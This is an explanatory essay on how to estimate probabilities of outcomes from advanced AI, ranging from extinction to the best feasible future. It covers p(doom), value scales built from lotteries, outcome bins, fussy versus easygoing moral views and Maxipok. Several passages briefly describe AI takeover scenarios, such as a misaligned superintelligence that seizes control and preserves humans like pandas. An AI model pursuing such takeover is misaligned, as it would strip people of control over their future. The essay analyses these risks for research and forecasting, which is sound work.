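# How likely are the outcomes between AI catastrophe and the best possible future, and how can their probabilities be estimated?

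## The range of outcomes and what a probability over it means

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover futures ranging from human extinction to a civilisation that makes nearly the best use of everything within its reach. People often reduce these forecasts to one figure, the probability of catastrophe, known informally as p(doom). That figure doesn't show how likely the outcomes between extinction and the best possible future are. For example, an AI system might share human values only in part, or serve its owners faithfully and nobody else. AI systems might also take over the world but leave people alive with a small share of its resources. Estimating the probabilities of such outcomes first requires a way to rank them and some idea of what a probability means for something that can happen only once.

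Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers, or people in general, want it to. These two groups can want different things. A system that carries out every order of the company that owns it is well aligned with that company, but everybody else may gain nothing from it or lose a great deal. Alignment can also be partial, succeeding in some respects and failing in others, so that the future keeps only part of its attainable value. An example would be a system that looked after human comfort but ignored human freedom.

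Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to AI as an extinction threat, says the leading AI companies have a nearer goal, which is AI general enough to do anything a human can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) describes systems that could come after that, running hundreds of times faster than people and forming groups far more effective than any human collective. Such systems could supplant companies and nations as well as individual workers. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), however, finds insufficient reason to believe that a superintelligence able to resolve major human problems is near enough to plan around. This doubt matters for reading forecasts because many are conditional. A person who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving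 this century, and extinction a 30% chance if it does, can truthfully report either 30% or 15%, leaving other causes of extinction aside.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values control the world. Such systems might kill everybody, or they might leave a human population on Earth and use the rest of the reachable universe for their own ends. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists a voluntary or involuntary handover of control to AI as a possible moment of lock-in. A lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power stay fixed for a very long time. A handover to systems that do share human values would be a lock-in but not a takeover.

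### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction and existential catastrophe are different events, although many writers use the terms interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* examines this definition in detail. Extinction is one way to destroy that potential, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several others: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Forethought describes an existential catastrophe without extinction that involves AI, in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control and creates a future of almost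 no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

Human extinction can also occur without catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. She also argues that the end of the biological species need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if some successor, biological or artificial, is as intelligent and as capable of feeling as humans are. Even a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing could in principle avoid being a catastrophe if those systems went on to create many other beings with good lives. That case may be far-fetched, but it shows that "everyone dies" and "the future loses its value" are separate claims that need separate probabilities.

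Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world and looks permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact costs humanity most of its future value, nobody alive at the time can be certain that one has occurred, because the regime may yet fall. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) instead defines a catastrophe by a large fall in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On this definition, the catastrophe happens when expected value falls, even if humanity later has an unlikely escape. A forecaster who uses it will therefore count some takeovers that the first definition excludes because humanity later recovered.

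In most of the literature, "catastrophe" fits the meaning of extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. What counts as a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the word "most", so the definition needs a scale for measuring how much potential is lost.

### A scale of value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to define a scale of value. They assign 0 to extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They assign 1 to the best feasible future, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Weighted by likelihood, only one possible future in ten thousand would be better.

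Every other future gets its value by comparison with a lottery between the best feasible future, worth 1, and extinction, worth 0. A future is worth 0.2 if it is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. If a lottery with probability *p* of a terrible future and 1 − *p* of the best feasible one is exactly as good as extinction, the terrible future is worth −(1 − *p*)/*p*. Its value is −1 if *p* is 0.5, and −10,000 if *p* is 1 in 10,001.

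A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that value doesn't jump at these thresholds. A rise from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, even though only the second crosses the 50% threshold.

A value of 0.5 represents a preference about risk, not a world with half as many happy people or lives half as pleasant. Anyone who assigns 0.5 to a peaceful, prosperous world has to prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction to getting that world for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems counterintuitive for futures that look wonderful, and they treat it as a reason not to assume that most good futures score low.

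The construction also assumes the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility. Given any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity). For any future that lies between two others in value, some lottery over those two is exactly as good (continuity). Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order (independence). Some moral views violate these axioms, most obviously views on which certain futures are not comparable, and the construction gives no number for them. A view can satisfy the axioms without being consequentialist, since it can rank all outcomes and still forbid some ways of bringing about the best ones.

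People can disagree about both ends of the scale. The upper end depends on beliefs about what is feasible, so a person who expects humanity to settle other galaxies and a person who thinks it will never leave the solar system mean different things by 1. At the lower end, Greaves points out that premature extinction is not enormously bad under some theories, including those that give strong priority to reducing suffering. People who hold such a theory still mark extinction as 0, but they will place many more futures below it.

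Which of two options has the higher expected value can depend on how much each outcome is worth, even when the probabilities stay the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 5% chance of extinction, and a 90% chance of what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and happy lives on or near an unspoilt Earth. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is worth 1, common-sense utopia 0.8, extinction 0 and dystopia −1, the cautious option has an expected value of 0.77 and the ambitious one 0.60. If common-sense utopia is instead worth 0.0001, as it might be to someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, the cautious option drops to about 0.05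 and the ambitious one stays at 0.60.

### Two ways to divide the range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, based largely on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity ends before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably defective. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

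AI could lead to any of the four, though they can be hard to tell apart. Bostrom counts intelligent successors as part of "humanity", so an AI that killed everyone and then built a technologically mature civilisation with nothing of value in it would fall under flawed realization, as would the panda case. A world government that banned all further technology out of fear of AI might count as permanent stagnation.

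The classification covers only catastrophes, so it helps little with outcomes that are good but far from the best. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both of MIRI, divide the whole range into seven bins and give each a benchmark instead of a cause. The "reachable universe" in the table is the part that people could in principle get to before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an alien civilisation stopped them.

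| Bin | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of splendid, merely human civilisations, whose members lead more fulfilled lives and suffer far fewer pointless misfortunes |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person of 2022 |
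| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same limits, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Only the top bin is defined by a number. The others are defined by comparisons, and people with different values will sort the same future differently. In common-sense utopia, for example, a hundred billion people live delightful lives around one star. That is a tiny fraction of the benchmark for Pretty Good, which is a whole reachable universe of decent lives. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to scale would have to put common-sense utopia in one of the Meh bins, while someone who thinks a flourishing planet already achieves most of what matters would put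 it in one of the two utopia bins.

Bostrom's classes don't match the bins one to one. An extinction that leaves nothing behind is an Unconscious Meh, because that bin includes an empty universe. Flawed realization can fall anywhere from the Meh bins down to Strong Dystopia, and someone with strict standards might also include parts of Pretty Good. The classes are useful for deciding which dangers to guard against. Someone who wants to assign probabilities to outcomes, as Soares did, will find the bins more suitable. There are other divisions, such as the five worlds of the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak.

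### Credence, distribution and measure

A probability for any of these outcomes is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. It cannot be a frequency, because no record exists of civilisations that built superintelligence. The textbook way to make a credence concrete is through bets: someone with a credence of 30% regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Bostrom's early paper *Existential risks* mentions market odds as one reading of a "best current subjective estimate", but adds that betting on human extinction would be foolish, since the winner could never collect. A comparison with a random draw avoids this problem. Someone with a credence of 30% in extinction considers it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls and 70 white ones.

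A probability distribution assigns a credence to each of a set of outcomes that exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen, so the credences sum to 1. Over the seven bins, it is a list of seven numbers. The value scale has infinitely many possible values, so a distribution over it requires a more general idea, called a measure. A measure is a rule that assigns a weight to every set of possibilities, such that the combined weight of two sets that don't overlap is the sum of their weights. For example, length is a measure of the points on a line. A probability distribution is a measure with a total weight of 1.

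The choice of measure can determine the conclusion. Suppose someone knows only that a future civilisation will put some share of its resources to good use, anywhere from none to all, and therefore spreads probability evenly over the share. If value equals the square of the share, the chance of a future worth less than 0.5 is about 71%, since the share must reach about 0.71 before its square reaches 0.5. If the same person had spread probability evenly over value, the chance would have been 50%. Treating all possibilities alike because one knows nothing therefore gives different results depending on which quantity one treats evenly. The same problem affects any claim that "most possible futures" are bad.

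People usually summarize a distribution instead of reporting all of it. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The median is the value that the future is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Very good and very bad outcomes can shift the mean even when they are unlikely, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme they are. The most common summary in debates about AI is the probability that the future's value will be above some threshold.

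### One distribution, several chances of success

Suppose a forecaster, Ada, holds the beliefs in the next table. All the numbers are invented. For simplicity, each bin has a single value, and the last column gives the probability that the outcome falls in that bin and people survive. Even Unconscious Meh includes some cases where people survive, because AI systems could spare one planet but fill billions of galaxies with lifeless machinery, and that universe would contain very little conscious experience.

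| Bin | Probability | Assumed value | People survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10% | 0.97 | 10% |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | 35% | 0 | 10% |
| Weak Dystopia | 4% | −0.1 | 4% |
| Strong Dystopia | 1% | −1 | 1% |

Ada's probability that things go well depends on what counts as success. If success means that people survive, it is 70%. If success means at least 20% of attainable value, the threshold one prediction market uses for an "okay" outcome, it is 45%, the sum of her top three bins. It falls to 25% if the threshold is 50% of attainable value, and to 10% if it is 90%. Ada can therefore tell one audience that humanity will probably survive and another that the odds against success are nine to one, without contradicting herself. Her p(doom) also depends on the definition. It is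 30% if doom means extinction and 75% if it means the loss of most of humanity's potential.

A second forecaster, Ben, has the same table as Ada. If Ada reports the probability of survival and Ben reports the probability of a near-best future, they will give 70% and 10%, and may well argue about the difficulty of alignment even though they agree on it. Technical terms can cause the same confusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "Surviving" for the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. For Ada and Ben, that probability is 45%, well below the 70% chance that people are still alive.

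Summaries of the whole distribution differ just as much. The mean of Ada's table is about 0.23, but the median is 0.02 because half of her probability lies in the bottom four bins, whose best value is 0.02. The mean is also sensitive to extreme values. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill include a moral view that sets the worst feasible future at −10,000. With that value in the last row, the 1% chance of Strong Dystopia lowers the mean to about −100, while the median and all the chances of success stay the same.

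A difference in values can shift the threshold figures too. Someone who accepts all of Ada's probabilities but values Pretty Good at 0.05 would report a 25% chance of reaching a fifth of attainable value, where Ada reports 45%. A similar disagreement arose in the discussion of the forum post *p utopia is more important than p doom*. One participant called a superintelligence aligned to normal human values a big win, and the post's author replied that such an outcome hardly counts beside utopia in the expected-value calculation. They disagreed about how much the outcome is worth, and evidence about AI systems would not have settled that.

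Forecasters can also give similar figures for the mean and the chance of a mostly-great future while disagreeing about the outcomes in between. Suppose a third forecaster gives extinction a probability of 75% and the best feasible future 25%. This forecaster agrees with Ada on the chance of a mostly-great future (25%) and nearly agrees on the mean (0.25 against Ada's 0.23), but gives no probability to Weak Utopia or Pretty Good, to which Ada gives a total of 35%.

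## How a theory of value shapes the distribution

A forecaster who knew the probability of every physical future would still need a theory of value to place those futures on the scale. Under some theories, most futures in which people survive and prosper score nearly as high as the best feasible one, while under others they score so close to 0 that they barely differ in value from extinction.

### One missing component

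Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that value is fragile. Human values have many components, and he thinks losing just one could make the future almost worthless even if all the others survive. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list of components whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. A powerful AI that shared every human value except this one might find the best experience and replay it forever. An AI that cared about human feelings but not about whether they had a real cause might fill the universe with minds that feel they have made great discoveries when they haven't. If an AI didn't care about consciousness, there might be real discoveries but nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission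 would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

The argument depends on how strongly an agent optimises the future. A person who never got bored would lead an odd life but do little harm to others. The harm comes when an agent reshapes everything within reach to score as high as possible on an incomplete list of values, because it will give up any amount of a missing value for a tiny gain in a listed one. If many agents have to compete or bargain, no single list determines the whole future. Competition might also preserve some values, since an agent that never gets bored with repetition may adapt badly to a changing world.

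The same reasoning applies to people. If two people's values still differ slightly after long reflection, a universe that one of them optimised might be worth little to the other. Fragility therefore matters for futures where humans stay in control, as well as for AI takeover.

### Flaws in a happy world

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a fuller case in *No Easy Eutopia* and apply it to futures that nearly everyone would welcome. Their test case is common-sense utopia, a world where a hundred billion happy inhabitants choose freely among many cultures, settle disputes by bargaining instead of war, and cause very little suffering to animals or digital minds. Someone who thinks abundance and freedom are basically enough will rate this world as at least mostly great.

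The two philosophers find that judgement intuitive. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their summary of the essay, compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the guarantee, which would imply that common-sense utopia is worth well over 0.1, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

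One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasons is historical. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong. They think the present is no exception, because the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views point to other flaws, such as more than 70 million abortions a year, mass extinction of species, or extreme inequality.

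These examples show that a society can have a severe flaw that most of its members don't notice. They are weaker evidence of how often a much richer, better-informed society would have one. People eventually abolished legal slavery, and further progress might remove other wrongs without anyone aiming at an ideal future. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond to this objection by listing about a dozen questions that abundance alone would not settle.

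Digital minds could come to outnumber biological ones by far, and no policy on how to treat them is safe on all reasonable moral views. If people own them as they own software today, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been. Even if they enjoy their lives, owning them may be wrong in itself, and switching them off may count as death on an enormous scale. If they instead get full rights, including the vote, their population could grow much faster than the human one, so that they soon hold most of the votes and control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values have a special importance might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

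Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, raises a similar problem. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everybody's wellbeing. Critical-level views count only each person's wellbeing above some positive level and subtract any shortfall below it. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing. The simplest version, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed, multiplies average wellbeing by a factor that rises with population size, but more and more slowly.

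As a made-up example, suppose a civilisation can support either 1 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. In the table, the better of these two futures has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. The table uses a critical level of 10 and, for the variable-value view, the square root of the population.

| View | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion people at 5 |
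|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.2 | 1 |
| Critical-level | 1 | −5.6 |
| Variable-value | 1 | 0.5 |

A forecaster who considers the two futures equally likely would report a mean of 0.6 on the total view, −2.3 on the critical-level view and 0.75 on the variable-value view. The chance of a mostly-great future would be 50% on the first two views and 100% on the third. Better forecasting would not remove these differences, and philosophers are unlikely to find a theory that satisfies everyone. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* cites impossibility theorems showing that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a full set of axioms that each seem obvious.

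### Value as a product of factors

If one wrong answer can destroy most of the future's value, it may be better to multiply the components of value than to add them. Moorhouse and MacAskill build a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The product can be tiny even when the factors are high on average. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02.

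With five factors, the mean value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th is about 0.48. Nearly three quarters of futures fall below the mean because a small number of very good futures raise it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't give the chance that the product exceeds 0.5, but it follows from the model. The negative logarithm of each factor has an exponential distribution, so the sum of five of them has a gamma distribution. If L = −ln *x*, the chance that the product exceeds *x* is

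1 − *x*(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

For *x* = 0.5, L is about 0.693 and the chance is about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,330.

That figure understates the chance of a mostly-great future, because the value scale sets 1 at the best feasible future, not the theoretical maximum. The essay calls the 99.9th percentile "best feasible" when it describes the model, but its formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, where the product of five factors is about 0.64. Under that definition, a mostly-great future needs a product of only about 0.32, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

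These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that a single draw set all five, the value of the future would be the fifth power of that draw. It would exceed 0.5 whenever the draw exceeded about 0.87, which happens 13% of the time, and the mean would rise to 1/6. The chance of exceeding 0.5 would be about 170 times as high as with independent factors, and still about 20 times as high if value were measured against the best feasible future.

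Some correlation among the five factors seems likely, though perfect correlation is as unrealistic as perfect independence. A society that reasons carefully and lets people challenge received opinion has a better chance of getting both digital minds and population ethics right, while a dictator with strange ideas could get both wrong. The same factors can therefore support quite different forecasts, depending on how strongly one expects them to be correlated.

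Multiplying the factors is also an assumption. The next table compares multiplication with two other rules, using factors with the same range. The last column shows each distribution rescaled so that its 99.99th percentile equals 1.

| How the five factors combine | Mean | Chance of more than 0.5 | Chance of at least half the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
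| Lowest factor alone, independent factors | 0.17 | 3% | 6.5% |
| Product, factors that move together | 0.17 | 13% | 13% |
| Average, independent factors | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |

In support of multiplication, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that wealth is distributed roughly as one would expect if it were the product of many causes. They also describe someone with a good job, good friends and good health apart from severe depression, whose wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical life than to the best lives. This example counts against a simple average, but it fits the lowest-factor rule about as well as it fits multiplication, and a mostly-great future is about ten times as likely under the lowest-factor rule as under multiplication. The results also depend on the range of each factor. If each factor were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the mean of the product would be 0.59.

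Another objection is that none of the factors can be negative. A future full of suffering digital minds could be much worse than extinction, but the model gives it a value of at least 0. Letting the factors run from −1 to 1 would not solve this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a world that was terrible in two ways would count as good. The mean of 0.03 is therefore best read as a mean over futures no worse than extinction. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) says he generally focuses on making good futures better. He takes the risk of vast suffering seriously but expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He tentatively estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods.

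The mean also depends on the number of factors, and with a hundred it falls to about 10⁻³⁰. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter argued that in a world that fragile, even a successful effort to improve the future would leave many other factors wrong. Making the future ten times better might only raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. Most of the value at stake would then lie in worlds where value is not fragile. Someone who gives 90% credence to the hundred-factor model and 10% to a future worth 0.5 gets a mean of 0.05, almost all of it from the 10%. MacAskill accepted the point for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five. He added that people might still make the difference where society has got every factor but one right, or might improve all the factors together.

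### Fussy and easygoing views

The product model assumes that value depends on its components in a particular way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a more general approach, in which they call a moral view fussy if few futures come close to the best and easygoing if many do. To define this precisely, they use a probability distribution over futures in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it turns out to be. A view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future on that distribution is very low, say under 1%. The product of five independent factors is fussy by that standard, because the chance is 0.6%, but the lowest-factor rule is not.

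A fussy view of value does not by itself make a great future unlikely, because people or AI systems may deliberately aim for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. An overall forecast therefore also requires estimates of how likely people or AI systems are to aim at what is best and how well they would succeed.

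The first group of views is linear, meaning that the most value anyone could create grows in proportion to the resources available. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many happy beings. On linear views, a near-best future must use most of the available resources. Humanity could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A near-best future must also put those resources to the best uses if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, these are far better than almost all others.

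On a linear view, common-sense utopia is only about 10⁻²² as valuable as the best possible future, because it occupies one of roughly 10²² star systems within reach. This holds even if it uses that system perfectly. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would find that absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical.

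Moorhouse and MacAskill have two replies. First, a person can think the gamble is more valuable and still think it wrong to take, for example because nobody has the right to risk everyone's life for it. Second, they suspect that the intuition in favour of common-sense utopia is biased. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then raise their expectations when they get it. The inhabitants of a supposedly near-ideal world might do the same and discover how much better things could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this comparison has limits, since people in a flawed future might be perfectly content. The bias is a reason to trust the intuition less, but it doesn't show that common-sense utopia is worth as little as 10⁻²².

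Value might also grow faster than resources, or grow ever more slowly but without an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill set both possibilities aside as less plausible than the main alternatives and no more easygoing. Someone who wants to keep the common-sense judgement will probably turn to a view on which value has an upper limit.

### Views with a ceiling

On a bounded view, the value of a future cannot exceed a fixed limit, and each additional good thing adds less value as the total approaches that limit. For example, if value follows the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − 0.5ˣ, each unit of good covers half of the remaining distance to 1. The first unit brings value to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875.

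Whether a modest civilisation could get most of the way to such a ceiling depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is probably tiny, because the universe is vast and may contain a huge number of other civilisations. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line. Suppose humanity can add at most a thousandth of a unit to the universe's total. On the function above, using half of its resources well would then achieve 50.01% of the difference it could make, compared with exactly 50% on a linear view. A view with a ceiling on the value of the universe is therefore nearly as fussy as one with no ceiling. This argument would fail if Earth turned out to be the only source of value, because a ceiling for the universe would then also be a ceiling for humanity.

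The alternative is to apply the ceiling directly to the difference that humanity makes. If that ceiling is extremely high, the view is again close to linear. If it is low enough for common-sense utopia to reach half of it, the view has a real chance of being easygoing, depending on how it combines good and bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. Separate aggregation applies the function *f* to total goods (*g*) and to total bads (*b*), then subtracts the second result from the first, giving *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*). Joint aggregation subtracts bads from goods first and then applies the function, giving *f*(*g* − *b*).

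In the next table, one unit is a star system's worth of good or bad, and one good system cancels one bad system. Common-sense utopia therefore scores 0.5 by either method.

| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia (1 good system) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 good systems, none bad | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 good systems, 1 bad | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 10²² systems, 1 of them bad | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10²² systems, 10 of them bad | 0.001 | 1 |
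| A million galaxies of goods, a million of bads, and one common-sense utopia | 0 | 0.5 |

Under separate aggregation, a future can easily have enough good things, but keeping the bad ones rare enough is extremely hard. Once goods have reached their ceiling, another billion happy galaxies cannot compensate for a single bad star system. Bad things need to make up only one part in 10²² to cancel half of all attainable value. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. If bads count for more than goods, or have no limit of their own, an even smaller fraction is enough. Separate aggregation therefore leads to a fussy view, as linear aggregation does, but for a different reason.

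A commenter in the same discussion, possibly the one who raised the problem of many factors, found separate aggregation implausible because it is hard to say what the unit should be.

If the unit is a moment, every headache in a happy civilisation counts as a bad. If the unit is a whole life, only lives that are bad overall count, so headaches in good lives don't. The view could be extremely fussy in the first case and much less so in the second.

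Joint aggregation does give an easygoing view, since a future can contain a lot of suffering and still approach the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise several objections to it, including what they call scale tipping, which the last row of the table shows. A million galaxies of misery, an equal amount of happiness and one extra happy star system add up to a mostly-great future, but without the extra system the total is no better than extinction. It seems strange that so small a change could matter so much.

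Any view that puts a ceiling on the difference humanity makes faces another objection. It can rank option A above option B even though B gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value for the universe, and a better chance of reaching some, which decision theorists call a violation of stochastic dominance. Joint aggregation may also favour extinction. If good futures have a ceiling but bad ones have no floor, or a very low one, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. A moderate floor creates a different problem. In a world already near the floor, it could be worth risking any amount of further suffering for a 50% chance of enough happiness to offset the existing suffering.

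In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader proposed a version of Ng's variable-value view to avoid scale tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, except that negative totals keep growing in proportion to population. One more happy galaxy among countless others therefore barely changes the average or the effect of population size. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale tipping, but replied that the view still has to concern the difference humanity makes, or else it becomes linear in practice, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation. The commenter accepted these as important weaknesses.

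Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views form a narrow and rather implausible slice of all moral views. They support the claim of narrowness better than the claim of implausibility. They show that the common-sense verdict on a happy solar system is hard to turn into a consistent formula, and that the formulas that capture it have unattractive consequences. But linear views have unattractive consequences too, including the preference for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. How plausible an easygoing view is therefore depends on which consequences one finds easier to accept.

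### Uncertainty about the right view

Most people who think carefully about these views will be unsure which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their credence equally among three of them: an unbounded view that values common-sense utopia at 0.0001, and two bounded views that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so this person would slightly prefer a 54% chance of the best feasible future and a 46% chance of extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

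That average assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this assumption leads to absurd results. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have to cut the weight they gave the unbounded view by a factor of over a billion, just because more was now at stake on that view.

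Two other methods avoid this. One scales each view so that the typical spread of value across outcomes is the same for all of them. The other puts views on a common scale using cases where two views plainly agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is. For the cautious and ambitious options compared earlier, the simple average strongly favours caution. Equalising the spread makes the options nearly equal, with caution slightly ahead, and using points of agreement favours ambition by a wide margin. On both of the methods MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer, more is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future on the unbounded view than on the bounded views. They also give a counterargument. Before learning what the universe is like, someone with an unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in this one, which would leave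 that view with little influence here.

The probability of a mostly-great future is easier to calculate than the future's expected value, because it doesn't require a common scale for comparing value across views. Each view has its own threshold for a mostly-great future, so a forecaster can estimate the chance of passing each threshold and weight it by their credence in that view. Suppose the chance is 1% on fussy views and 60% on easygoing ones. A forecaster with 10% credence in easygoing views should report about 7%, and one with a third should report about 21%. In both cases most of the figure comes from the easygoing views, even though the forecaster thinks they are probably wrong.

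## Two clusters or a continuous spread

The invented forecaster Ada gave 35% of her probability to Weak Utopia and Pretty Good, which are far better than extinction but well short of the best feasible future. Some writers would give such outcomes almost no probability, because they think a civilisation that avoids catastrophe will probably end up close to the best. If they are right, knowing p(doom) is almost enough to know the whole distribution.

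### Bostrom's rule and the claim behind it

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that total utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority. He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also said that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they vary continuously.

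In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the two-group picture Dichotomy and define it in terms of the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, there is a lot of probability near zero, a lot near some high value, and little in between, and no action can move outcomes out of these two clusters. The last condition matters because people might be able to create something in between even if the distribution has two peaks today.

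MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*_b be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe under a baseline action, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. Let *K*_b be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*_x and *K*_x are the same quantities under action *x*. If catastrophe is worth 0, expected value is *P* times *K*, so the action changes it by

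*P*_x *K*_x − *P*_b *K*_b = (*P*_x − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*_x(*K*_x − *K*_b).

The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose there is a 1% risk this century that terrorists use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would eliminate that risk. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If there is no other risk of catastrophe, *P* rises from 0.99 to 1 and *K* falls to 0.95*K*. The existential impact is 0.01*K* and the trajectory impact is −0.05*K*, so forming the government lowers expected value by 0.04*K*. Under Maxipok, it would still be the right choice. Forming the government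 would raise expected value only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

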